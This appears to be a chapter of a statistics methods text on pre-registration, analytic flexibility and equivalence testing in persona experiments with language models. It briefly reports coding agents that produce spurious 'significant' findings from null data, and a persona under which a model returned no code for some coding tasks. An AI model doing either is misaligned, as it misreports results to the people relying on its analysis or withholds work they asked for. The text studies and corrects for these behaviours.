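Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, encountered several of these problems in one project. The study has one author, and nearly all of its evidence comes from one model, GPT-4.1. Sixteen personas, such as patient or impulsive characters, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation makes more sense when the game is likely to continue, because the other player can retaliate later.

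Nakajima tested whether any persona cooperated more when the chance of another round was 90% rather than 10%. Sixteen personas and two wordings of the rules made 32 candidates, each with six games per condition. One persona, p13, passed the registered test when its cooperation rate rose from 33% to 75%. Nakajima had predicted that none would pass and had written a discussion in advance that would present a pass as the main finding.

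But the rule accepted a pass from any of the 32 candidates without correcting for the number tested. After AI systems acting as reviewers pointed this out, Nakajima ran three permutation tests that covered the whole set of candidates. Candidates were eligible only if their cooperation rates were clearly away from 0 and 100% in both conditions, and the three tests checked this in different ways. Two gave p-values of 0.059 and 0.043 for p13. The third test, the most conservative, excluded p13, and the largest increase among its eligible candidates had a p-value of 0.77.

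The third test is not evidence against p13 either, because it could not have produced a significant result. With six games per condition, two eligible rates could differ by at most 33 percentage points, and even that difference would have given a p-value of 0.075. The p-value of 0.043 is not enough to establish the finding, because Nakajima chose all three tests after seeing the data. The paper no longer calls p13 a finding and now describes it as something to replicate.

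Each shuffle also repeated the eligibility check, because a permutation test has to repeat every step that helped select the result. When Nakajima instead kept the original list of eligible candidates, the largest increase changed in 14% of shuffles.

Another result from the same project is much stronger. GPT-4.1 without a persona cooperated in 0 of 40 decisions under one version of the rules, and in 37 of 40 after Nakajima reworded and moved the sentence about the chance of another round. Nakajima had selected this change too, by trying replacements for different parts of the prompt and keeping the one with the largest effect. But both figures come from new games played after that selection, 20 with each version. They do not show whether the new wording or the new position mattered.

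With the sixteen personas, the same edit raised average cooperation by 7 to 8 percentage points. Raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90% raised it by 8 points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to +33. The panel had still passed a realism check in three of four conditions, because its average cooperation fell within a broad range set in advance. That average hid a split between eight personas that cooperated 62% to 87% of the time, depending on the condition, and eight that cooperated 8% to 18% of the time.

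For the replication, Nakajima plans to name one persona or a small family of personas in advance, and to simulate the exact test to find how many games are needed for a real effect to reach significance.

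## What can pre-registration fix when a model can be rerun at will?

Corrections for multiple comparisons cover only the tests a study reports. An analyst who wants the lawyer persona to raise refunds can try one description of the lawyer, dislike the result, write another, and report only the last. The finished study would contain no sign of the earlier runs. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this. The researcher files a time-stamped record of hypotheses, prompts and analyses before the data exist, and readers can check the study against it.

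### How a search produces a persona effect

It takes little searching to find a persona effect that isn't real. In the earlier example with refund scores from 1 to 5, an analyst who tested one description per persona and ignored variation from wording would put the standard error of the gap at 0.06 instead of 0.29. Even if the lawyer persona had no effect, each new pair of descriptions would have about a 33% chance of producing a "significant" gap in the lawyer's favour, and five pairs would have an 87% chance of producing at least one.

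The analyst can also change the temperature, retry refusals, count unclear answers as refunds, or drop complaints that the lawyer persona declined to judge. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty such choices. To show their effect, Vaccaro tested for anchoring, a drift in models' estimates towards a number mentioned beforehand. Nine models, three system prompts and several other choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one well above the human range. Some of that spread comes from treating each of five questions as a separate version, whereas most studies would average over them.

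Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, found similar variation with personas. Models simulated 85 real survey participants under 252 combinations of model, temperature, demographic detail and question layout. The correlation between two attitudes was 0.26 among the real participants but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. With 85 participants, chance alone would produce a range roughly half as wide, so the choice of combination probably mattered too. Cummins also picked the combination that best matched the correlation in half of the participants, which was 0.17 in both the simulation and the human data. For the other half, the same combination gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.36.

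### How often do such choices change a conclusion?

The largest test concerns text labelling rather than personas. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced about 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels gave a significant difference where the human labels gave none, missed one that the human labels gave, or reversed its direction.

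Their overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{missed effects} + \text{reversals}}{2}$$

For GPT-4o, the three rates were 26%, 32% and 4%, which give a risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, and choosing conclusions at random would give about 62%. These are the risks for a researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt without looking for a particular result.

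A researcher who searches across models and prompts can reach many more wrong conclusions. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels.

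Seven models with at least five prompts each make at least 35 combinations, and each combination gives a false positive about 27% of the time. If their errors were independent, nearly every null hypothesis would have had at least one false positive, but about 30% had none. The combinations therefore tend to be wrong about the same hypotheses, so a robustness check in which several of them agree is weaker evidence than it looks.

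These error rates come partly from the significance threshold. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.06 and the model labels gave 0.04, Baumann and colleagues counted an error even though the results were almost the same. False positives reached nearly 70% close to the threshold, but errors remained common far from it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why a time stamp is weaker evidence here

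In a study with human participants, a registration filed before recruitment is good evidence that the researcher had not seen the results. With a model, the analyst can get results before registering. They could run the whole refund study on Monday, register on Tuesday the version that worked, and run it again on Wednesday. The registration would describe Wednesday's run accurately but omit the search that came before it.

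The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs one dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because cheap experiments make it easy to keep trying variations until one works. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because it lets others reproduce the reported result but not find out how many other prompts the researcher tried.

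AI agents that analyse data make it even easier to search for a significant result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. An agent's search can be repeated, unlike a human's. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent, run it on subsamples of the data, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If it chooses that analysis λ times as often when the result looks favourable as it does overall, the corrected p-value is λ times the original. One agent had a λ of 2.42, which would turn a p-value of 0.03 into 0.07. The method cannot correct for a person who rewrote the agent's instructions after seeing results.

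### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make the time stamp meaningful again. The researcher develops the study on current models, registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the developer can have tuned a prompt to that model in advance. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies.

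The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where a dishonest researcher would be looking for an effect that did not exist. In one, models decided whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers assumed none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and decided which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should have had fewer calories about half the time.

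Thomas and colleagues used 11 configurations. Some nudged the model towards the wanted answer, such as one that described the intervention as promising. Others added worked examples, raised the temperature or judged ten items at once. They ran these on 20 models from four developers and checked whether each false result recurred on the next model released. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their published results.

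| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as a false result | At least 3% "AI" | At least 53% "Day 2" |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Did not recur on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| False results as a share of all usable results | 12% | 24% |
| Expected not to recur if successive models were unrelated | 88% | 76% |

On the food diaries, the protocol blocked about as many false results as we would expect if each model's result were unrelated to the last one's. Many of these false results were probably noise. A model answering at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Two of the configurations used the same prompt at temperature 0 and differed only in a sampling setting that should have no effect at that temperature. At least one of the two reached 53% in eight models, but both did in only four. Thomas and colleagues chose a low threshold to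 detect small shifts, and they give 59% as the level needed for statistical significance. Only two of the 184 usable results reached that level, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a strong, clearly significant false result would carry over to the next model.

The food-diary results are better evidence for committing in advance. Of the 18 models with usable results, 15 gave a false result under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to try all 11 configurations would usually have obtained one. A researcher who had to commit to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have obtained one in 12 of 44 cases. Waiting for a newer model is not enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false result under some configuration.

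Those six models were a prospective test. Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given false results on the preceding model, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Even if the seven were independent, the 95% interval for this success rate of six in seven would run from 49% to 97%. GPT-5.4 was not among the pilot models listed in the registration. If the starting point had been GPT-5.3, all five of its false results would have disappeared.

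The protocol's drawbacks are small. When the researchers added real effects to the food-diary data, measurements on the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement on the same model did. The median wait for a new release was about 10 days.

Pre-registration offers less protection against a bias that models share. On the food diaries, prompts with worked examples gave false results on eight models, and five of those results recurred on the next model. If a description of the lawyer said "You always put the customer first", refunds would probably rise on every new model, but the experiment would not show that being a lawyer was the reason. Researchers who pre-register therefore still need to test several descriptions.

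### What does a failed repeat mean?

Thomas and colleagues knew that their effects were false, so a failure to recur was always the correct result. In a persona study, nobody knows in advance whether an effect is real, and a real effect may be absent on the next model. Even a new version of the same judge can behave differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), changing the version lowered average scores by 0.31 for a Qwen judge and raised them by 0.30 for a Gemma judge.

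A successful repeat of a persona study on a new model is strong evidence for the effect, while a failed repeat is only weak evidence against it. For a rough estimate, suppose that real persona effects carry over to half of new models, and that the second study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is there and a 5% chance of a false positive. The repeat then fails 95% of the time if the original effect was false and 57.5% of the time if it was real. Starting from even odds, a failure raises the probability that the original effect was false from 50% to only 62%, while a success lowers it to 11%.

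The analyst can reduce this ambiguity by also repeating the study on the original model with new items. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* did this with 1,000 consumer complaints that the study had never rewritten or scored. Its author, Colin Priest, fixed the sample and the analysis in advance, then ran the analysis once. If the lawyer effect disappears on the new complaints too, it was probably a product of the search. Readers have to trust that the analyst had not secretly tried the new complaints beforehand, whereas the next-model protocol makes such secret trials impossible.

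The original model may also become unavailable. While *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) was under way, a provider restricted access to one of the judges. The study kept the data already collected, did not substitute another model, and reported one affected analysis with and without that judge.

### What should a registration disclose?

Vaccaro recommends registering the exact model version, the date of access, every setting and the full text of every prompt. The researcher should state in advance how to handle refusals and unreadable answers. If the study will test several prompts or models, the registration should list them all, and the paper should report them all. Finding an effect in three out of three models is good evidence if the researcher named those models beforehand, but much weaker if they were the best three of six.

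The most important thing to add to a pre-registration for a model study is the pilot history, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Picking the prompt with the largest effect out of fifteen is a legitimate use of a pilot, but readers should expect that effect to shrink when the prompt is tested again. A dishonest researcher can still leave runs out, as Vaccaro acknowledges, although lying on the record is riskier for the researcher than not reporting pilots at all.

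Plans can include decisions that depend on the data if the researcher writes the rule first. One of Vaccaro's examples is a rule to switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Vaccaro also asks journals and conferences to have authors say whether they registered a study and, if they didn't, why. Funders could make registration a condition of grants.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) handles unforeseen changes by dating every amendment and, for changes made after seeing data, reporting the verdict under both the old and the new choice. But pre-registration cannot fix a badly chosen test, as Nakajima's uncorrected search through 32 candidates showed.

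### Seventy minutes late

Bellibatlu and colleagues registered only part of JudgeSense, the benchmark that measured how rewording changes judges' verdicts. They recorded their plan as commits, which are dated versions of the files in a code repository. In one commit, made before the full run, they set the main measure, how to estimate it, and the rule that an effect is present if its confidence interval excludes zero. They had already run a small trial on three judges, but its output did not enter the results.

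The researchers added their plan for handling multiple comparisons in a second commit, about seventy minutes after the first judge's full results. The same commit added minimum sample sizes and the accuracy thresholds for deciding whether a task could distinguish good judges from bad ones. For two of the four tasks, the researchers set the threshold when they could already see the accuracies. They disclose all of this and describe those thresholds as post hoc.

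Seventy minutes would rarely matter in a study with human participants, but here it was enough time for results to influence the plan. The late additions made it harder to establish an effect, so there is little sign that the results influenced the plan in the researchers' favour. Readers can treat the main measure as registered and the line between confirmatory and exploratory results as a later decision. A public registry provides better proof of timing than a commit, because authors can alter a commit's date.

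### A registration for the refund study

The following registration combines these recommendations with the controls and corrections from earlier sections.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The lawyer persona changes the share of complaints that receive a refund. |
| Models | One exact model version, then the first eligible model released after registration. Eligible models are full-size, general-purpose models from four named developers that give a usable verdict on at least 95 of 100 practice complaints. |
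| Personas | A consumer-rights lawyer, a neutral office role, two personas with irrelevant details, and no persona. |
| Wordings | Ten descriptions of the lawyer, each paired with a neutral description of the same length and structure. The full text of every prompt is attached. |
| Items | 1,000 complaints not used in the pilot, drawn at random. The registration includes a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. |
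| Repeats | Two runs of every prompt on every complaint, in random order, at temperature 1 where the model allows it. |
| Parsing | Only "refund" and "no refund" count, ignoring capitals and final punctuation. Any other answer gets one retry and is then recorded as a refusal or a format error. |
| Missing verdicts | A complaint without a usable verdict under either prompt in a pair is left out of that pair. If more than 2% are missing under any prompt, the result is also reported with all missing verdicts counted as refunds, and again with all counted as rejections. |
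| Primary contrast | The refund rate under the lawyer descriptions minus the rate under their neutral partners, tested at the 5% level. The standard error treats both descriptions and complaints as random. |
| Family of tests | One primary test for each model, supporting a claim about that model only. On each model, comparisons of the lawyer and the two irrelevant personas with the plain prompt form a second family of three, with Holm's correction. Everything else is exploratory. |
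| Smallest effect of interest | 4 percentage points, because the company would not change its prompt for less. |
| Pilot history | Every prompt, model and setting tried so far, with the provider's usage log. |
| Changes | Dated, with results under both the old and the new choice if the analyst had seen any data. |

The design requires 46,000 verdicts per model. Before registering it, the analyst should use the pilot to check that it can detect a 4-point effect. Suppose the gap varies between pairs of descriptions with a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose also that the lawyer persona turns 6% of complaints into refunds and another 2% into rejections, which gives a standard deviation between complaints of about 28 points. The standard error is then

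$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{10} + \frac{28^2}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

and the study has about an 85% chance of detecting the effect. With only three pairs of descriptions, the chance would be about 30%.

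## How can a study show that a persona makes no practical difference?

Suppose the company runs the registered refund study and finds that the lawyer persona raises refunds by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3. The gap is not significant (p = 0.44), but the p-value does not show whether the persona makes a practical difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result has two possible causes. Either no effect large enough to matter exists, or one exists and the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

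Researchers often infer that there is no effect from a non-significant result alone, which doesn't justify that conclusion. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of those articles made this inference.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested author personas by having two models review conference papers that named prestigious institutions, obscure ones or none. Alharbi concludes that author identity did not influence how often the models found errors planted in the papers, because the p-values were 0.19 and 0.49. The p-value of 0.19 is for an odds ratio of 1.09 for prestigious authors, which implies a 95% interval of about 0.96 to 1.24. With a detection rate of 12%, an odds ratio of 1.24 would mean that the models found nearly 15% of the errors when the authors looked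 prestigious. The data do not show an effect that large, but they don't rule it out.

### How small an effect could the study detect?

Power is the probability that a study gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a chosen power, usually 80%, to detect. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away for this to happen 80% of the time. So

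$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

For the refund study, this is about 3.6 points. If the lawyer persona really raised refunds by 2 points, the study would miss the effect about two times in three.

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable effect for each combination of judge and task in JudgeSense, their benchmark of how rewording changes verdicts. In 36 of the 87 combinations with a stable enough judge, the estimated effect was smaller than that minimum. These included 10 of the 24 combinations for factuality, 13 of 20 for preference, 13 of 24 for relevance and none of the 19 for coherence. They call these results "uninformative rather than null".

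That label is too broad. Sixty-eight of the 87 results were significant in the researchers' exploratory analysis, so at least 17 were both significant and below their minimum detectable effect. This is possible because an estimate between about 2 and 2.8 standard errors from zero is significant but smaller than the minimum detectable effect. Other results below the minimum detectable effect are informative because they are precise and close to zero. On relevance, rewording changed Qwen 3.6 Flash's agreement by +0.002, with a 95% interval of −0.014 to +0.018. This interval rules out a loss of 0.02, which the researchers considered meaningful. On preference, DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement fell by 0.023, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.058 to a gain of 0.012, so the data are consistent with a loss, no change or a small gain. The minimum detectable effect is useful for planning a study,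 but the interval is more informative once the data are in.

The formula also needs the right standard error. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, a 2026 study of AI teams, had data from only 12 clusters, so it estimated power by simulation. It added effects of known size, repeated its actual analysis 1,000 times for each size, and counted how often the result was significant. For one outcome, the test could not reliably detect any effect in the range it tried. A persona study with three or four descriptions per persona has a similar problem, and simulation can reveal it before anyone pays for the verdicts.

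More runs sometimes allow a study to detect smaller effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which sampling more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. But if most of the uncertainty comes from how the analyst worded the persona, only testing more descriptions of that persona will reduce it much.

### Testing whether an effect is small enough

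No study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test asks whether the effect lies inside limits fixed in advance as too small to matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests, reverses the ordinary null hypothesis by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the limit, then trying to refute that assumption in each direction. If *d* is the estimated gap and the limits are −Δ and +Δ, the two test statistics are

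$$z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{d + \Delta}{SE}, \qquad z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{d - \Delta}{SE}$$

Suppose a persona changes the refund rate by 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.2, and the limits are ±1 point. The upper statistic is (0.3 − 1)/0.2 = −3.5 (p = 0.0002), and the lower one is (0.3 + 1)/0.2 = 6.5, with a smaller p-value. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the gap passes the equivalence test. If the standard error is 0.6 instead, the lower test still passes (p = 0.015), but the upper test fails, with a statistic of −1.17 (p = 0.12). A gap of more than 1 point remains plausible, so the result is inconclusive.

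A 90% confidence interval for the gap gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests. A study can declare equivalence if the whole interval is inside the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true gap cannot be both above the upper limit and below the lower one.

Combining the equivalence test with an ordinary test of difference gives the four outcomes that Lakens describes:

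| Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Conclusion with limits of ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.63 | Any effect is negligible |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | −0.69 to 1.29 | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.17 to 0.83 | There is an effect, but it is negligible |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.51 to 2.49 | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |

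In the first two rows, the study with the higher p-value has the weaker evidence of equivalence. Someone who treated a high p-value as support for "no effect" would therefore rank the two studies in the wrong order.

The smallest effect of interest in the registered refund study was 4 points. A gap of 1 point with a standard error of 1.3 has a 90% interval from −1.1 to 3.1, so the company can conclude that any effect is below 4 points. The company would have about an 85% chance of reaching that conclusion if the persona had no effect, but only about a 46% chance if the true effect were 2 points, which is still within the limits.

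Narrow limits require a much larger study. To have an 80% chance of passing at ±1 point when the true effect is zero, a study needs a standard error of about 0.34. If the variation across descriptions and complaints stayed the same, the refund study would need roughly 144 pairs of descriptions and 14,400 complaints, instead of 10 and 1,000.

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) narrowly failed to show that a persona made no practical difference to correctness. They gave models coding tasks under personas and registered limits of ±0.3 standard deviations. An engineer persona who favoured short code lowered the share of tests that Claude Opus 4.8 passed from 0.92 to 0.90. The 95% interval for this effect did not fit inside the limits, so the researchers did not claim that the persona left correctness intact. Their reported p-values imply a standard error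 of about 0.12 standard deviations. At that precision, the interval would fit inside the limits only about 40% of the time even if the persona had no effect.

### Who sets the limits, and when?

A limit is best based on a decision that depends on it. The company chose 4 points because it would not change its prompt for a smaller difference. A regulator worried about discrimination might choose a much lower limit for the same system.

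Other studies can show which effects a proposed limit would treat as negligible. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in model decisions, with a median size of 3.1 points and a range of 1.5 to 6.0. Almost half of these biases could count as negligible under limits of ±3 points, but none would under limits of ±1.

When there is no practical basis for choosing a limit, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. This keeps the test feasible, but it gives the smallest studies the most lenient limits. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which tests possible distortions in a sycophancy benchmark, set limits of ±15.2 points for one comparison because it used fewer items. The estimate fell within those limits, but its uncertainty range extended beyond them, and the paper rightly calls the result "unresolved, not confirmed null". Even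 a pass would have left room for an effect of up to 15 points, which is hardly negligible. Another comparison, with 196 items, passed with limits of ±4.5 points.

Researchers who choose limits after seeing the results can pick the ones that their data satisfy. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, note that it is unclear how much bias this introduces. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the tightest limit that the data support, which for an ordinary equivalence test is

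$$|d| + 1.645 \times SE$$

For the 0.3-point gap, this is 0.63 points if the standard error is 0.2 and 1.29 points if it is 0.6. Readers can compare the figure with whatever limit matters to them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its results this way.

Critics object that reporting such a limit is not a test, because the data pass it by construction. Koobs and Koning reply that practical decisions rarely depend on a single fixed limit, and that an upper bound on the effect is more useful to decision makers than a pass or fail result at one limit. Their argument is persuasive for readers with different stakes, but a bound does not show whether the researcher's own prediction was right. A study can report both the bound and a test of that prediction if it fixes the confidence level in advance. If researchers try several levels and keep the most convenient one, the usual guarantee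 no longer holds.

### Could the judge have responded to anything?

A small gap is uninformative if the judge's verdicts don't depend on its input. A study can rule this out with a positive control, a change to the input that should alter the verdict.

Alharbi's review scores show why such a study needs a control. The two models gave papers almost the same average score whether the authors seemed prestigious, obscure or anonymous. But when the models saw only the text, they also gave every group of papers an average score of 7.0 to 7.2, including the groups that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 and 6.8. Because the scores barely followed quality, they are little evidence of whether prestige would sway a more discerning judge. The error-detection results have a better control, since an instruction to check claims against the evidence raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%.

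A control should also show that the test can detect an effect in the direction of interest. In the coding study by Salomon and colleagues, a research-librarian persona lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.92 to 0.67, partly because 12 of its 60 responses contained no code. The tests could therefore detect harm, but scores were already so close to 1 that the tests could hardly have detected an improvement, as the researchers acknowledge.

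In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models apply explicit rules to loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. Some prompts included an emotional story from the applicant, and others a neutral passage of similar length. The story changed approvals by −0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4, inside limits of ±3. In a planned positive control, the researchers changed a decisive fact, such as raising a credit score from 672 to 700 when the threshold was 680. The models then gave the correct decision 82.2% of the time.

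The failures behind that average were concentrated in two grade-appeal scenarios, where the models gave the correct decision only 44% and 55% of the time. In those scenarios, the models' lack of response to emotional stories is weak evidence of good judgment, because they often failed to respond to relevant evidence too.

Chun and Elkins also found that 2.9% of decisions differed between the emotional and neutral versions, with 45% of the changes in the applicant's favour and 55% against. They attribute these changes to chance, which is plausible. But the near balance shows only that the average hardly changed, which could also happen if the story helped some applicants and hurt others.

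### Thirty-six ways to write one complaint

*Same Facts, Different Remedy*, published in November 2026, measures averages and individual decisions separately. Its personas are the people who write complaints, not roles given to the judge, and their writing style is the judge's only information about them.

Its author, Colin Priest, took real complaints about banks from a US government database. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, independently rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, which combined two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three social classes. They were instructed to change the style but keep every fact. After exploring 2,000 complaints, Priest registered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 72,000 rewrites of 1,000 new complaints.

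Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged their own rewrites and returned a single label. The third system, Jev, judged both sets of rewrites and returned a probability for each remedy. Priest measured the difference between two of Jev's answers as how much probability would have to move between remedies to turn one into the other.

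| Two answers from Jev | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Same text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| Same text, with the options in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Same style, rewritten by the two models | 0.091 |
| Different styles, rewritten by the two models | 0.092 |

When the rewriting model changed, different styles were only 1.1% further apart than the same style (95% interval 0.7% to 1.5%), consistent with the registered prediction of less than 5%. In a later analysis of variance components, persona effects shared by both sets of rewrites explained 1.6% of the within-complaint variation in Jev's probability of awarding money. Nearly all of that came from styles that helped some complaints and hurt others.

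The average gaps were small but not zero. Nine of 12 registered predictions about their direction held, with older, college-educated and higher-class styles receiving slightly more generous remedies. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap in monetary awards, which were 0.47 points higher for college-educated styles (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83). This effect is detectable but within limits of ±1 point, as in the third row of the earlier table.

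Priest chose those limits after seeing the results and treats them only as benchmarks of size. They are fairly wide, because GPT-4o-mini awarded money in just 8.6% of cases, so a gap of 1 percentage point would be more than a tenth of that rate. The education gap would pass with limits as narrow as about ±0.8 points, but not ±0.5. When Priest pooled the new complaints with the exploratory ones, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low social class was 0.84 points, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.11, which does not pass even at ±1.

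An average can also understate the effect of a style that is easy to recognise. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (money), GPT-4o-mini's education gap was 0.053 where Jev could recognise the intended education level from the text, and 0.009 where it could not. This is another reason to check that a persona is recognisable before interpreting a small gap.

### How strong are the positive controls and the rewrites?

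For 200 of the new complaints, GPT-4o-mini wrote one version that added a documented bank error with a specific loss, and another that made the problem the customer's own fault. The difference in remedy between the two versions was 49 times GPT-4o-mini's largest style gap, 75 times Jev's and 387 times GPT-5-mini's. Priest had registered a minimum ratio of five.

These ratios show that every system responded to the facts in the complaints. GPT-5-mini's ratio of 387 is higher than GPT-4o-mini's, even though it responded less to the facts (1.28 versus 1.58 on the scale from 0 to 2). Its ratio is higher because its largest style gap was only about 0.003, and dividing by a number so close to zero gives an unstable result. A documented bank error is also a very strong cue, so a control designed to shift awards by only a point or two would better show whether the study could detect effects near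 its limits.

The variance analysis leaves a larger uncertainty. A further 39% of Jev's variation within complaints came from combinations of complaint, style and rewriting model. Much of this is probably incidental phrasing. But if one model made working-class writers sound apologetic and the other made them sound angry, the effects of those portrayals would also be in the 39%. The analysis cannot separate the two explanations because each model produced only one rewrite per style. The 1.6% is therefore an estimate of the persona effects that both models' rewrites share, and the total could be larger. Several rewrites of each style by each model would help to separate persona effects from incidental phrasing.

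Some rewrites also changed the facts. Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7%. Both caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits, but they agreed little on which ordinary rewrites were faulty, so the true rate is uncertain. Removing every rewrite that either model flagged or that changed a dollar amount reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement between styles only to 94% of its previous level. Altered facts therefore probably do not explain most of the disagreement, though this check covered only 40 complaints.

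### Small average gaps and unstable decisions

For each system, Priest measured how often two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about money.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles with different decisions | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.6–3.3% |
| Complaints with different decisions somewhere among the 36 styles | 14.6% | 22.9% | 10.0–12.6% |

Jev has a range because Priest converted its probabilities into decisions using two thresholds, chosen to match how often each GPT model awarded money.

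The 3.8% rate is low partly because most complaints never receive money in any style. If GPT-4o-mini awards money to one version of a complaint, there is about a 22% chance that it refuses money to another randomly chosen version. For GPT-5-mini, the chance is about 28%.

These figures are compatible with the small average gaps because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two styles receive different decisions on 38 of 1,000 complaints, with 21 favouring the first style and 17 the second. The gap is 4 complaints, or 0.4 percentage points, and would pass an equivalence test if its standard error were small enough.

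The instability may not be a persona effect either. For Jev, two rewrites in the same style differed almost as much as two in different styles, so most of the variation came from the rewriting itself. Repeat noise also contributes. When Priest reran GPT-4o-mini on identical texts, the model's choice among the three remedies changed 2.8% of the time.

Attempted fixes also affected the two problems differently. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version of 500 complaints in one plain, polite style before deciding. This cut its education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, although a rerun on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions. Rewriting did not detectably make individual decisions more stable, and it reversed two of Jev's gaps. A majority vote over three standard styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about money only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due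 to chance.

The refund study's limit of ±4 points applies only to the average refund rate. If the company also wants to claim that the lawyer persona does not affect which customers get refunds, it needs a second limit. It could measure how often verdicts differ between a lawyer description and a neutral one, subtract how often they differ between two descriptions of the same persona, and set a limit on the result. Repeat noise shrinks this gap, so the analyst should compare majority verdicts from several runs, or probabilities where the model provides them.

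## On which tasks have persona effects proved large or small?

A limit of 4 percentage points may suit refunds, but other tasks need different limits, which researchers can set more sensibly if they know how large an effect to expect. Published persona effects range from 92% of the variance in a score to a change of 0.08 percentage points in a judge's accuracy.

Those two figures are not on the same scale. A share of variance depends on which personas the researcher chose, while a change in accuracy misses verdicts that change in opposite directions and cancel out. Studies of simulated people often report how well a model's answers match real people's, but a persona can change answers a great deal without making them more accurate.

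### Describing the persona

The largest effects occur when a model answers questions about the character it is playing. In *Stable Personas*, seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no persona. Each model completed a questionnaire about those symptoms, scored from 0 to 36, in 50 separate conversations for each combination of persona and prompt format. The average score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one, compared with 14.7 for no persona. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance, the prompt format for 0.5% and the choice of model for 0.3%.

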